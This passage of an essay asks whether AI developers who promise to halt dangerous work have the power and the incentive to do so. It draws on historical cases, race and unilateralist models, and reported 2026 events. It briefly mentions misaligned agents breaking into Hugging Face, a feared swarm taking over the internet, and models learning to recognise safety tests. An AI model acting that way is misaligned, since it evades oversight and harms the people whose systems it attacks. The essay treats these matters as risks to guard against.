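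Historians have no way to establish what share of the Los Alamos scientists who faced Rotblat's choice left on principle. Dividing Rotblat's one departure by the roughly 6,000 people who lived there in 1944 would be absurd, because many of them were not scientists, had not joined because of Germany, or did not know that the German project had failed. Norris says that Groves tried to limit the spread of that news to keep the scientists working, and people who never heard it never faced the choice. Some invented figures show how much the rate could vary. If 50 scientists had joined mainly because of Germany and knew the truth by December, 2 per cent of them left. If there were 20, it was 5 per cent. If another four of those 20 also left on principle but gave family or health as the reason, it was 25 per cent.

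The record of halts has the same problem. *Science* will publish a moratorium that 40 people sign, but nobody records a proposal that was dropped over dinner. Anyone who collects famous examples will therefore find too many successful halts and too few failed attempts, but will also miss people who stopped without telling anyone.

Selection also affects who decides whether to stop. Born and Meitner had no say in whether Los Alamos should continue after Germany's defeat, because their scruples had kept them away. If the researchers who worry most about AGI refuse to build it, they will leave the decision to people who worry less. But some worried researchers join for Rotblat's reason, to keep somebody worse from building it first, and after a few years they may have acquired other reasons to stay.

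## Whether the person who would stop has the power to stop

Rotblat could leave Los Alamos, but he had no say in whether the laboratory went on building the bomb. A developer who says "I would stop" may mean that she would halt the project, or only that she would object, refuse a particular task, or resign, as Rotblat did.

### Four powers

A developer who resigns takes away one person's labour. One who refuses a task, such as removing a safety check or starting a training run, keeps her job, at least for now. One who objects, to her manager or in an open letter, tries to persuade other people to stop. Only someone with the power to halt the work can end it while others still want to do it. When Rosenbacke and colleagues ask who in an AI company can stop a system, they don't count people who can only recommend a stop, request a delay or publish their concerns.

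| | Resign | Refuse a task | Object | Halt the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff researcher | Yes | Yes, but may lose her job | Yes, often with partial evidence | No |
| Safety lead | Yes | Can withhold approval | Yes, to senior executives | Only if company rules say so |
| Chief executive | Yes | Can decline to order the work | Yes, with a large audience | Yes, while the board supports her |
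| Board | Members can | Can withhold consent | Yes, to the chief executive | Formally, mainly by replacing the chief executive |
| Investor | Can try to sell | Can refuse new money | Yes | Rarely, except by starving it of money |

Someone who refuses a task can halt the work if nobody else can do it. If only three engineers know how to keep a huge training run from crashing, together they can stop it for a while. Companies try not to depend on so few people, for ordinary business reasons. A safety lead whose approval the company requires is in a stronger position, but her superiors can usually change the requirement or replace her.

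The worked example of the four conditions used 0.7 as the chance of having enough power, which might suit a developer near the top of a company. For a staff researcher, 0.05 may be closer, though that figure is also invented. With the other chances unchanged, her willingness to stop would prevent the harm in fewer than one case in a hundred.

Even the power to resign varies with a person's finances. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote that he would try to arrange his life so that he could comfortably afford to leave Anthropic and to see its shares lose value. He admitted that some risk of distorted incentives remained. A commenter asked why he was taking shares when he might one day have to judge that further training was unsafe. A researcher with a large mortgage and unvested shares has the same right to resign, but would find it much harder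 to do so.

### Coxon left and Hubinger stayed

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He had worked at both companies on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had been at Anthropic for four months and gave up the first shares he would have received after six, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

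According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026), Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not properly taken in what was at stake. Anthropic's staff had, he said, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no competitor would act as responsibly. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he worried about what would come next, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought that fear of OpenAI and of China was sometimes excessive and helped people justify pressing on. Because Coxon left before he saw the harm he feared, he avoided the problem of noticing it too late, but he also gave his employer no particular act to correct.

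Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied publicly that Coxon was right. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his estimate of a greater than 10 per cent chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* reports that he later clarified that he considered today's models low risk and was worried about much more capable successors.

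Hubinger's reply did not explain why he was staying. Stanciuc infers that he had accepted the argument, which Coxon rejected, that a company that stops gives the lead to whoever worries least. This is plausible, but it is a journalist's interpretation. Two of Hubinger's views give him some reason to stay. He believed the company was doing its best, and he thought the danger lay in later models, which would leave time for his research to help. He had also argued, in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), that the best route to a pause was for companies to commit to stopping when a model's abilities outran their safeguards, with clear conditions for starting again.

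Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher who stayed, wrote in a personal capacity that developers carry on because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against less responsible developers. An outsider can't tell how much each reason matters to a given person, and the person may not know either.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to reporters. *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post by paddo (2026), reports that the company later told CBS it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN he mostly agreed with Coxon. But the two differed on what to do. Coxon had said that preventing a race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Amodei had just published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, but he wrote in it that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".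 He also promised in the essay to give outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic, similar to its employees' access, and Altman made the same promise for OpenAI.

Amodei's essay came out four days after Coxon resigned, but it is hard to credit Coxon with prompting it. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to support a way to "deliberately pace" AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a slowdown just before Coxon resigned. paddo notes that the essay had a coordinated launch involving four chief executives, which would have taken some planning.

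Nobody has publicly traced a cancelled or delayed model to Coxon's departure. Both companies had already paused some work after the summer's break-ins, before he left. Nolan reports that both were said to be developing more powerful models, and OpenAI had begun training one on 28 August. Coxon's resignation did bring his objection a large audience. His first post had 169 million views within five days, by paddo's count, compared with 6 million for the 2024 post in which Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's alignment work, explained his resignation. paddo attributes the difference to the colleagues who confirmed what Coxon said. If that is right, Coxon's warning reached so many people partly because Hubinger and Marks were still at Anthropic to support it.

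### The night before Challenger

Coxon warned about dangers that may be years away. The engineers who built the booster rockets for the space shuttle Challenger had a specific objection to a launch planned for the next morning, and the people who could call it off were listening, but the engineers still failed to stop it.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, held a telephone conference with NASA. The forecast for the launch was unusually cold, and Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues feared that the rubber O-rings in the booster joints would not seal quickly enough in the cold to hold back the burning gas. Their vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature at the coldest previous launch.

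According to the presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by William Rogers, NASA's managers attacked the recommendation. One said he was appalled by it but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for a few minutes to talk among themselves. Boisjoly and another engineer argued their case again, then gave up when they saw they were not persuading the managers. A senior manager told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then decided to recommend the launch, without asking the engineers to vote. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

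Everyone involved had some power. Boisjoly objected. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the new recommendation, so a manager in Utah signed and faxed it. Lund came closest to having the power to stop the launch, because NASA had said it would not overrule his company, but he gave way after about half an hour. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the rule that a single "no-go" from any station holds a rocket launch. But Thiokol had changed its "no" to a "yes" before its recommendation reached the officials who made the final decision, and the commission found that those officials never learned of the original advice.

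The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers broke no rules, and that over several years both they and the engineers had come to accept damage to the O-rings as normal. The engineers' evidence about cold was also thin. The worst gas leak had occurred on the coldest launch, but another had occurred at 75°F. The engineer Roger Boisjoly complained that the meeting had required them to prove that the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove that it was safe. A safety lead at an AI company could be in the same position, with one alarming test result, one reassuring result and a release due the next morning.

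### Permission to stop work

Some dangerous industries have tried to solve this problem by giving everyone the power to stop work. Under "stop-work authority", any worker on an oil rig or a building site may halt a job that looks unsafe, and the employer promises not to punish them for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a similar practice at Toyota, where any worker on the production line can pull a cord to stop the line.

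Workers who have the power to stop often don't use it. Weber and colleagues studied what helps or hinders workers in using it in a 2018 *Safety Science* article whose title begins "We can stop work, but then nothing gets done". Hazards are common in such jobs, so a crew that stopped for every one would never finish. Stopping also causes a visible delay that burdens the worker's colleagues and her employer's client. She looks timid if nothing was wrong, and she may get no credit if something was, because nobody sees the accident she may have prevented.

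A worker can also change how the work is done instead of stopping or carrying on as before. Havinga, Bancroft and Rae make this point in the title of a 2021 article in the same journal, *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* A roofer who dislikes the wind may move to the sheltered side, tie on another rope or work more slowly, which is usually sensible. At an AI company, the equivalents are extra monitoring, a narrower release or another round of tests, and the hypothetical developer with the sabotaging model chose one of them. Each adjustment may be reasonable, but a group that can always make another may never consider stopping.

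Workers on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, had the authority to stop work. On 20 April 2010 a pressure test on the well gave abnormal readings. The crew and supervisors from BP, which was in charge of the well, discussed the readings, accepted a mistaken explanation and carried on. The well blew out that night and 11 people died. Federal investigators concluded that the failure to stop work after several warnings had contributed to the disaster. The men had persuaded themselves that the well was sound, so it is hard to say how far they carried on because they lacked the nerve to stop and how far because they saw no reason to. In 2013 American regulators required offshore operators to have stop-work policies. This was probably worthwhile, but the rig's crew had already had the authority that such a policy gives.

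A company could give every researcher a button that suspends a training run. It would help most if people used it often, for small things, so that pressing it didn't feel like an accusation. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that a stop authority nobody has used or tested "is a claim, not a fact". Pausing for an hour to check a strange result would use up some computing time. But the company could then restart the run without the researcher's agreement, so somebody else would still decide whether the work continues.

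### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's board appeared to have the most power to stop. In 2023 a nonprofit controlled the company, and its directors had to put its mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, ahead of any duty to investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. On paper, the directors could have shut down the company's most valuable project without asking its investors.

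On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors, including Toner, dismissed Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and gave few details. Greg Brockman, the company's president, lost the chairmanship and resigned the same day. By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it despite having voted for the dismissal. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return under a new board that kept only one of the four directors who had dismissed him.

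The directors removed Altman but did not order anyone to stop training a model. Emmett Shear, whom they appointed interim chief executive, said they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm that reviewed the episode for the new board found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concern about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of its development.

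The episode shows how a formal power can fail. The directors' votes were valid, and nobody could have forced them to give way. But they controlled a legal entity whose value lay largely in its staff, who could leave. If the directors had held out, Microsoft might have employed nearly everyone who knew how to build OpenAI's models, and it already had a licence to much of the technology. According to the employees' letter, the directors had told the company's leaders that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That could have been true if destroying the company had ended the work, but the work would probably have moved to Microsoft.

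Employees had money at stake as well. Before the dismissal, investors were preparing to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Many employees also liked Altman, or were angry that nobody would explain the decision. Staff might be much more supportive of a board that halted a project and showed them clear evidence of danger. But the evidence would have to persuade them within a few days, which is how long OpenAI's directors lasted after the dismissal.

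The staff's victory also shows that researchers can have power when they act together. A company can replace one employee who threatens to resign, but 700 making that threat can overturn a board, and they could use it to stop a project. Google's employees came close to stopping one in 2018. Thousands signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google announced that it would not renew the contract. But Maven was a small part of Google's business, and employees could oppose it without risking their shares. The employees who signed the July 2026 petition asked a government to help with pacing, whereas OpenAI's employees had threatened to resign within the week.

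### Founders with voting control

The third condition appears to be met if the person who would stop is a founder who controls most of the company's votes. No board could dismiss such a founder for halting a project, because the founder could replace the board. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, has long held a majority of the votes at Meta through special shares that carry ten votes each.

A founder who controls the company has considerable power to stop. The founder could order an immediate end to a training run, and the engineers would probably obey. Shareholders might sue, but American courts usually leave honest business decisions alone, and a founder with a written record of the danger would have a reasonable defence. Rosenbacke and colleagues claim that AI companies cannot slow down because of the capital behind them. That claim is too strong for a controlling founder, at least for the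 first few months.

Keeping the project halted would be harder, because contracts for computing power and data centres still require payment when the chips are idle. In an invented example, a company stops developing new models but continues to sell its old ones. It has $30 billion in cash and owes $35 billion a year for computing power, salaries and interest. Customers gradually leave for better models, so its revenue is $40 billion in the first year, $20 billion in the second and $10 billion in the third. Its cash rises to $35 billion in the first year, falls to $20 billion in the second and runs out late in the third. A founder could stretch the money by dismissing staff or renting out the idle chips, but the companies most eager to rent them would be competitors who were still training models.

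Lenders might act sooner, since loan agreements often allow them to demand early repayment if a borrower's finances deteriorate. If the company went bankrupt, the founder's votes would lose most of their force. A court would oversee the sale of assets to repay creditors, and those assets might include the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that make it work. The buyer might then resume the work the founder had stopped. The founder could delete the weights beforehand, but creditors might sue over the destruction of a valuable asset, and the researchers who had trained the model would still know how to train another. They might leave to do so rather than wait for the founder to change course. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's employees threatened to move to Microsoft after the board fired Sam Altman.

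A founder with voting control may therefore be able to halt the work for months or a couple of years, far more than Coxon, Boisjoly or OpenAI's directors could manage. That might be long enough to repair a dangerous system or persuade a government to act. But the same votes protect a founder who refuses to stop, and a safety lead who can't persuade the founder has nobody else inside the company to appeal to.

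## Whether one developer's halt prevents the harm

If one company halts its work, another may build the same system. Developers who expect this often conclude that they have no reason to stop. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. He told *The New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have".

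### The argument from replacement

Hinton was looking back on work he had already done, but a developer can use the same thought to decide what to do next. In full, her argument runs:

1. If I stop, someone else will do the work.
2. They will do it about as soon as I would have, and the result will be about as harmful.
3. I have a reason to give up valuable work only if that makes the outcome better.
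4. So I have no reason to stop.

A developer who thinks someone else would do the work if she stopped could be right but misjudge how soon. Several people independently worked out the main method for training neural networks, so someone else would probably have done Hinton's work eventually. But he kept working on neural networks through decades when most AI researchers had given up on them, and without him the field might have developed years later.

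Some developers make the stronger claim that stopping would make things worse because whoever replaced them would be less careful. According to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026), Joe Benton, who left a safety team at Anthropic in September 2026, described safety researchers who feel caught between two harms. If their companies stop, "other, less conscientious people take their place", and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm themselves.

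Bernard Williams gave the best-known example of this stronger version in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, he has small children, and his wife's job is a strain on the family. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will continue its work anyway, and that if George refuses, the post will go to someone with no scruples, who would do the research faster.

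If only outcomes matter, George should take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive later. Williams doubted that this was the right answer, and he objected even more to how obvious utilitarianism makes it seem. He thought each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the convictions his life is built on, and Williams thought it absurd to ask him to set it aside whenever someone else's plans change which choice has the best outcome.

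Williams also stipulates that the older chemist knows who would get the job if George refused it, whereas a developer has to guess who would replace her. A manager who wants her to stay may tell her that her replacement would be reckless, or she may come up with the idea herself when she has shares at stake.

### Glover's beans

Jonathan Glover discussed this argument in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). People who say this may mean that someone else would do the same thing, or that their share is too small to matter. The friend in the *Advice for AI makers* thread, who thought he would make little difference to the field, meant something close to the second.

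Glover answered him with a story about a hundred bandits who raid a village of a hundred people, each taking one villager's lunch. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's bowl of a hundred beans. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but the villagers go hungry again. Glover concluded that someone who contributes a hundredth of a harm is responsible for a hundredth of it, even if nobody could detect that part alone. A researcher who improves a dangerous system by one per cent can't dismiss her contribution as too small to matter.

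Glover's bean example doesn't rebut the claim that someone else would take a refuser's place. If a replacement were ready for every bandit who stayed at home, the villagers would go hungry whoever refused. Glover accepted that outcomes may then give no reason to refuse, though he warned that people overlook side effects such as the example they set. He also considered a stricter view, which he named after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who had said that a person can refuse to take part in lies even if lies come to rule the world. Glover was reluctant to make this an absolute rule, because it could require people to refuse to take part in wrongdoing even when refusing would greatly harm others.

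### Redmon stops and YOLO continues

Joseph Redmon's case shows how quickly others can continue work that a developer abandons. He created YOLO, a system that finds and labels objects in images fast enough to work on live video. In February 2020 he wrote on Twitter that he had stopped doing computer vision research because, although he loved the work, the military applications and privacy concerns had become "impossible to ignore". In April, Alexey Bochkovskiy, who had maintained his own version of Redmon's code, published YOLOv4 with two colleagues. It was faster and more accurate than Redmon's last version. The company Ultralytics released a YOLOv5 in June, and other groups have since released many more versions.

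Redmon had already published his code and methods, so others could continue from where he stopped. Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret, and a rival would have to reproduce their latest work or hire the people who did it. A halt before publication therefore delays competitors longer than a halt after it. Nobody knows how much better object detection would be today if Redmon had stayed, but others released YOLOv4 only two months after he quit.

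### What a halt can achieve anyway

Even if another developer would certainly take the halted one's place, the delay may be worthwhile. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for alignment research. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about how dangerous ones behave, but would be more valuable now.

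A single company's halt would probably cause a delay of less than a year. One commenter on *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted online in May 2026, estimated that the companies he or she trusted least were two to five months behind the leader. The earlier invented example had a 20 per cent risk of killing eight billion people. If a year's delay would cut that to 15 per cent, and each month counted equally, three months would cut it by 1.25 points and save 100 million lives in expectation. But if the company that took over the lead was careless enough to add two points to the risk, the halt would do more harm than good. The decision can depend on small differences in how careful the developer thinks her rivals are, and she is badly placed to judge that.

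Skill is also scarcer than the argument assumes. A company can fill a vacancy, but the person it hires would otherwise have worked elsewhere, perhaps for a competitor, so part of the loss shifts to another employer. The loss is large if the person who leaves is one of a few who can do the job, and small if she is only slightly better than the next candidate. This reply is getting weaker as AI does more of the research. The person who posted the May proposal thought companies still needed their researchers, but agreed that it might soon be too late for a walkout to have a major impact.

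Another reply is that taking part in a serious wrong matters in itself. We don't excuse a hired killer because the client could have hired someone else. A developer who believes this has a reason to stop even if stopping saves no one. That makes her more believable when she says she would stop, because on Kavka's account, intending to do something requires a reason to do it.

Every developer can also excuse carrying on by saying that the others would. If five leading companies all say this, all five may be right, but only because the others are acting on the same excuse. They could prevent the harm by stopping together.

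This works only if the people who would do the work share the worry. A company that sees no danger would carry on after the other four had stopped. There is some evidence that the worry is widespread among the leading developers. The 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July petition asking for American help with pacing, included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. But some companies' leaders didn't sign, and signing a petition is much easier than halting.

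### When one of five carries on

Even developers who agree on what counts as dangerous can read the evidence differently. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg discuss situations in which any one member of a group can act for all of them. In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne strain of the virus. Most of them think publishing would be too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

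The unilateralist's curse comes from honest mistakes. Each person estimates how much more good than harm an action would do, and some estimates are too high. If everyone follows their own judgement, the person with the highest estimate decides whether the action happens, and that person is more likely than the others to have overestimated. The highest estimate tends to be more extreme in a larger group, so harmful actions happen more often.

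Suppose five developers are working on a harmful path, and each has a 0.9 chance of halting when it should. If they judge independently, the chance that all five halt is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. With ten developers, it is about 0.35. For the chance that all five halt to reach 0.9, each would need about a 0.98 chance of halting. The worked example of the four conditions used 0.4 as the chance that a halt holds. That is roughly the figure for a developer with four competitors if each competitor has a 0.8 chance of halting too, since 0.8⁴ is about 0.41.

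Developers' judgements are correlated because they read the same papers and often see the same incidents. If their judgements matched perfectly, the chance that all of them halted would be 0.9 however many there were. Partial agreement also helps. Suppose each developer halts with a probability of 0.99 when the evidence is clear, which is 80 per cent of the time, and 0.54 when it is unclear. The average is still 0.9, but the chance that all of them halt rises to about 0.77 for five developers and 0.72 for ten. In the unclear cases, though, all five halt less than 5 per cent of the time. If every company relied on the same test and models had learned to recognise it, the companies' judgements would also match, but they would all carry on.

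But competition can make a company less likely to halt after its rivals do. Once four companies have halted, the fifth could have the whole market to itself. If its chance of halting then fell to 0.5, the chance that all five halted would be 0.9⁴ × 0.5, or about 0.33.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position compare their reasoning before acting, or defer to the group. Someone who can't talk to the others should ask what it would mean to be the only one who goes ahead. If several competent people have considered the same question and held back, that is evidence against her judgement. The advice applies mainly to a developer who wants to continue after the others have halted, because one who halts alone leaves the others free to carry on.

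### A model of the race

In the unilateralist's curse, developers carry on because they misjudge the danger, but they may also carry on when they judge it correctly. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed how in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 report later published in the journal *AI & Society*.

Several teams race to build the first AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. If a team wins, *s* is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so its progress is *c* − *s*, and the team with the most progress wins. Every team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

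Suppose every team's capability is public and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by an amount *d*. To overtake a leader whose safety is *s*, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just under *s* − *d*. Winning like that is worth *s* − *d* to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up holds back as long as

*s* − *d* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

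So the leader sets its safety level at *d*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. If its lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.4, it chooses 0.5, which leaves an even chance of disaster, although both teams would much prefer to avoid one. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2.

Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and more enmity between them can each raise the danger, especially when skimping on safety affects who wins the race more than skill does. More surprisingly, information can raise it too. Teams take the fewest precautions when they know everyone's capability, because a team that sees a rival close behind knows that a small cut in safety may decide the race.

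Teams in the model can't choose to stop, but removing one shows what a halt might do. With only two teams, if the leader leaves, the other has nobody to beat and can take every precaution. The chance of disaster falls from 50 per cent to zero. Adding a third team, 0.05 behind the second, changes nothing while the leader stays in, because the second team is still the leader's closest rival. But if the leader leaves, the second team leads by only 0.05, and its safety is 0.05/0.4, or 0.125. The chance of disaster rises from 50 per cent to 87.5 per cent. A conscientious leader would therefore want to know how close the remaining teams were to each other as well as to her.

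These figures depend on the strong assumptions that there is a single prize, that teams choose their level of safety once, and that they know exactly how much risk each precaution removes. Because of that knowledge, none suffers from the unilateralist's curse. Real companies release a new AI system every few months and can learn from each other's accidents. They can also make agreements, which the model leaves out. Information that makes the race more dangerous in the model could help companies check whether rivals were keeping an agreement.

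### Stopping if the others stop

Developers in a race are often willing to halt or slow down if their competitors do the same. This conditional willingness is reasonable but fragile. Suppose a company values a halt by everyone at 10, carrying on after all the others have halted at 8, everyone carrying on at 4, and halting while anyone else carries on at 0. If *p* is the chance that all the others halt, halting is worth 10*p* and carrying on is worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so the company should halt only if *p* is above two-thirds. With four competitors who decide independently, it would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that each one would halt. Five such companies might all carry on, even though each prefers a joint halt, because none of them is that sure.

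Company leaders and staff said much the same in 2026. Before Amodei's September essay, Anthropic had argued that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider public deliberation that was missing (quoted in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Downes's 2026 commentary on the essay). The July petition described intense pressure on each company and country "not to unilaterally slow". One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, added that nobody was willing to stop alone. Siddiqui (2026) reported on 11 September, in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, that Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, though agreement might be difficult.

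Amodei published his essay the next day. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because the agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned systems might do. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

He proposed three steps. First, every leading company would let in outside evaluators to check its practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators access immediately, whatever its competitors did, but it did not commit to slowing down alone.

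Altman replied that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier and would match the promise on evaluators (Reece, *Pacing the frontier*, 2026). In a longer answer, he backed independent auditors and shared standards but said that pacing did not mean an end to innovation (Kanchwala, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct" (Hindustan Times, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026).

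Two of the four promised to let evaluators in, and neither Musk nor Hassabis was reported to have promised anything. Giving evaluators access doesn't slow a company down, but it could matter a great deal, because companies that can check on one another may trust each other enough to halt together. Amodei called it the key step for verifying any commitment on pace.

### The lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini challenged even this much agreement in court. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They argue that the companies made an illegal deal, largely on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say a slower pace would give subscribers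 less for their money.

The plaintiffs would have to prove that the four executives made a deal, and agreeing in public doesn't necessarily mean they did. But Amodei had anticipated the problem and had asked the US government to mediate talks between companies or at least to grant "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman had answered that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work.

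American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, but a company is generally free to decide alone to produce less. The joint slowdown these companies say they want therefore carries the greatest legal risk, while a halt by one company, which they think would not achieve much, carries little. The suit also gives a reluctant company a respectable reason to put off an agreement. Still, the plaintiffs reasonably argue that rivals who agree to compete less may be serving themselves. The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

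### November's promises

In November, Amodei came closer to the claim Joy had made in *Wired*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first, expects great benefits, and believes AI can be built safely. He adds in brackets, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

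Unusually, this promise as worded doesn't depend on what competitors do. It also makes sense, because if nobody can build AI safely, there is little point in building it first. But the trigger seems to be a belief about AI in general, so a frightening result from one model might only persuade Anthropic that it had trained that model badly. Like Joy, Amodei doesn't say what evidence would change his mind, and Anthropic had already dropped an earlier commitment to pause alone.

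Amodei also argues that staying in the race lets Anthropic influence other companies, which the argument from replacement leaves out. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. A company that halted would lose some of this influence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which induces others to race. Both effects are plausible, and Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, but nobody can observe how fast its competitors would have moved without Anthropic in the race.

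He proposed laws, including speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and wrote that Anthropic had taken the first voluntary steps toward following such rules.

On 30 November Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control of the future, and that every leading company should be willing to say the same. They proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which could loosen as safety methods improved. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested perplexity as a measure, which records how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is about as uncertain about the next piece of text as if eight options were equally likely.

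According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. It argued that cautious companies needed shared rules to avoid being left behind, and pointed to its own pause in September, which had come "at a real competitive cost". Pausing despite that disadvantage is better evidence of OpenAI's willingness to stop than its statement is. But OpenAI used the pause to argue that it shouldn't have to pause alone again.

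| | Undertook to do alone | Wanted others to join in |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Give evaluators access; take first steps toward proposed rules; stop if Anthropic came to believe AI could not be built safely | Limits on the rate of progress, set by industry and law, and talks with China |
| Altman | Give evaluators access; never build superintelligence at the price of human control | Shared standards and capability limits |
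| Musk | Nothing reported | Agreed with Amodei |
| Hassabis | Nothing reported | Agreed with Amodei's direction |
| Signatories of the July petition | Nothing | An international effort, with US support, to develop tools for pacing |

### A pledge for researchers

The May proposal would let staff commit to a conditional halt without waiting for their employers. Each researcher would promise to stop work that advances AI capabilities for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees at each leading company signed the same pledge. The proposal does not set *K* or *N*. Researchers could keep the promise by taking unpaid leave or by doing only safety research at work. The proposal names seven companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, and is inspired by the biologists who gave up work on mirror life.

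Nobody would have to walk out alone, or be 90 per cent sure that everyone else would join, because no one would act until enough people had signed. Signatories would give their real names and prove where they worked, but a website would show only a running total for each company, without naming the companies. It would publish the names if every company reached the threshold.

It also gives each company's staff a veto. If each of the seven had an independent 90 per cent chance of reaching the threshold, the chance that all seven did would be about 48 per cent. Leaving out the Chinese companies would make the overall condition easier to meet, but those companies could then carry on. One commenter thought even a one-year pause would need people from xAI, Musk's AI company, to take part.

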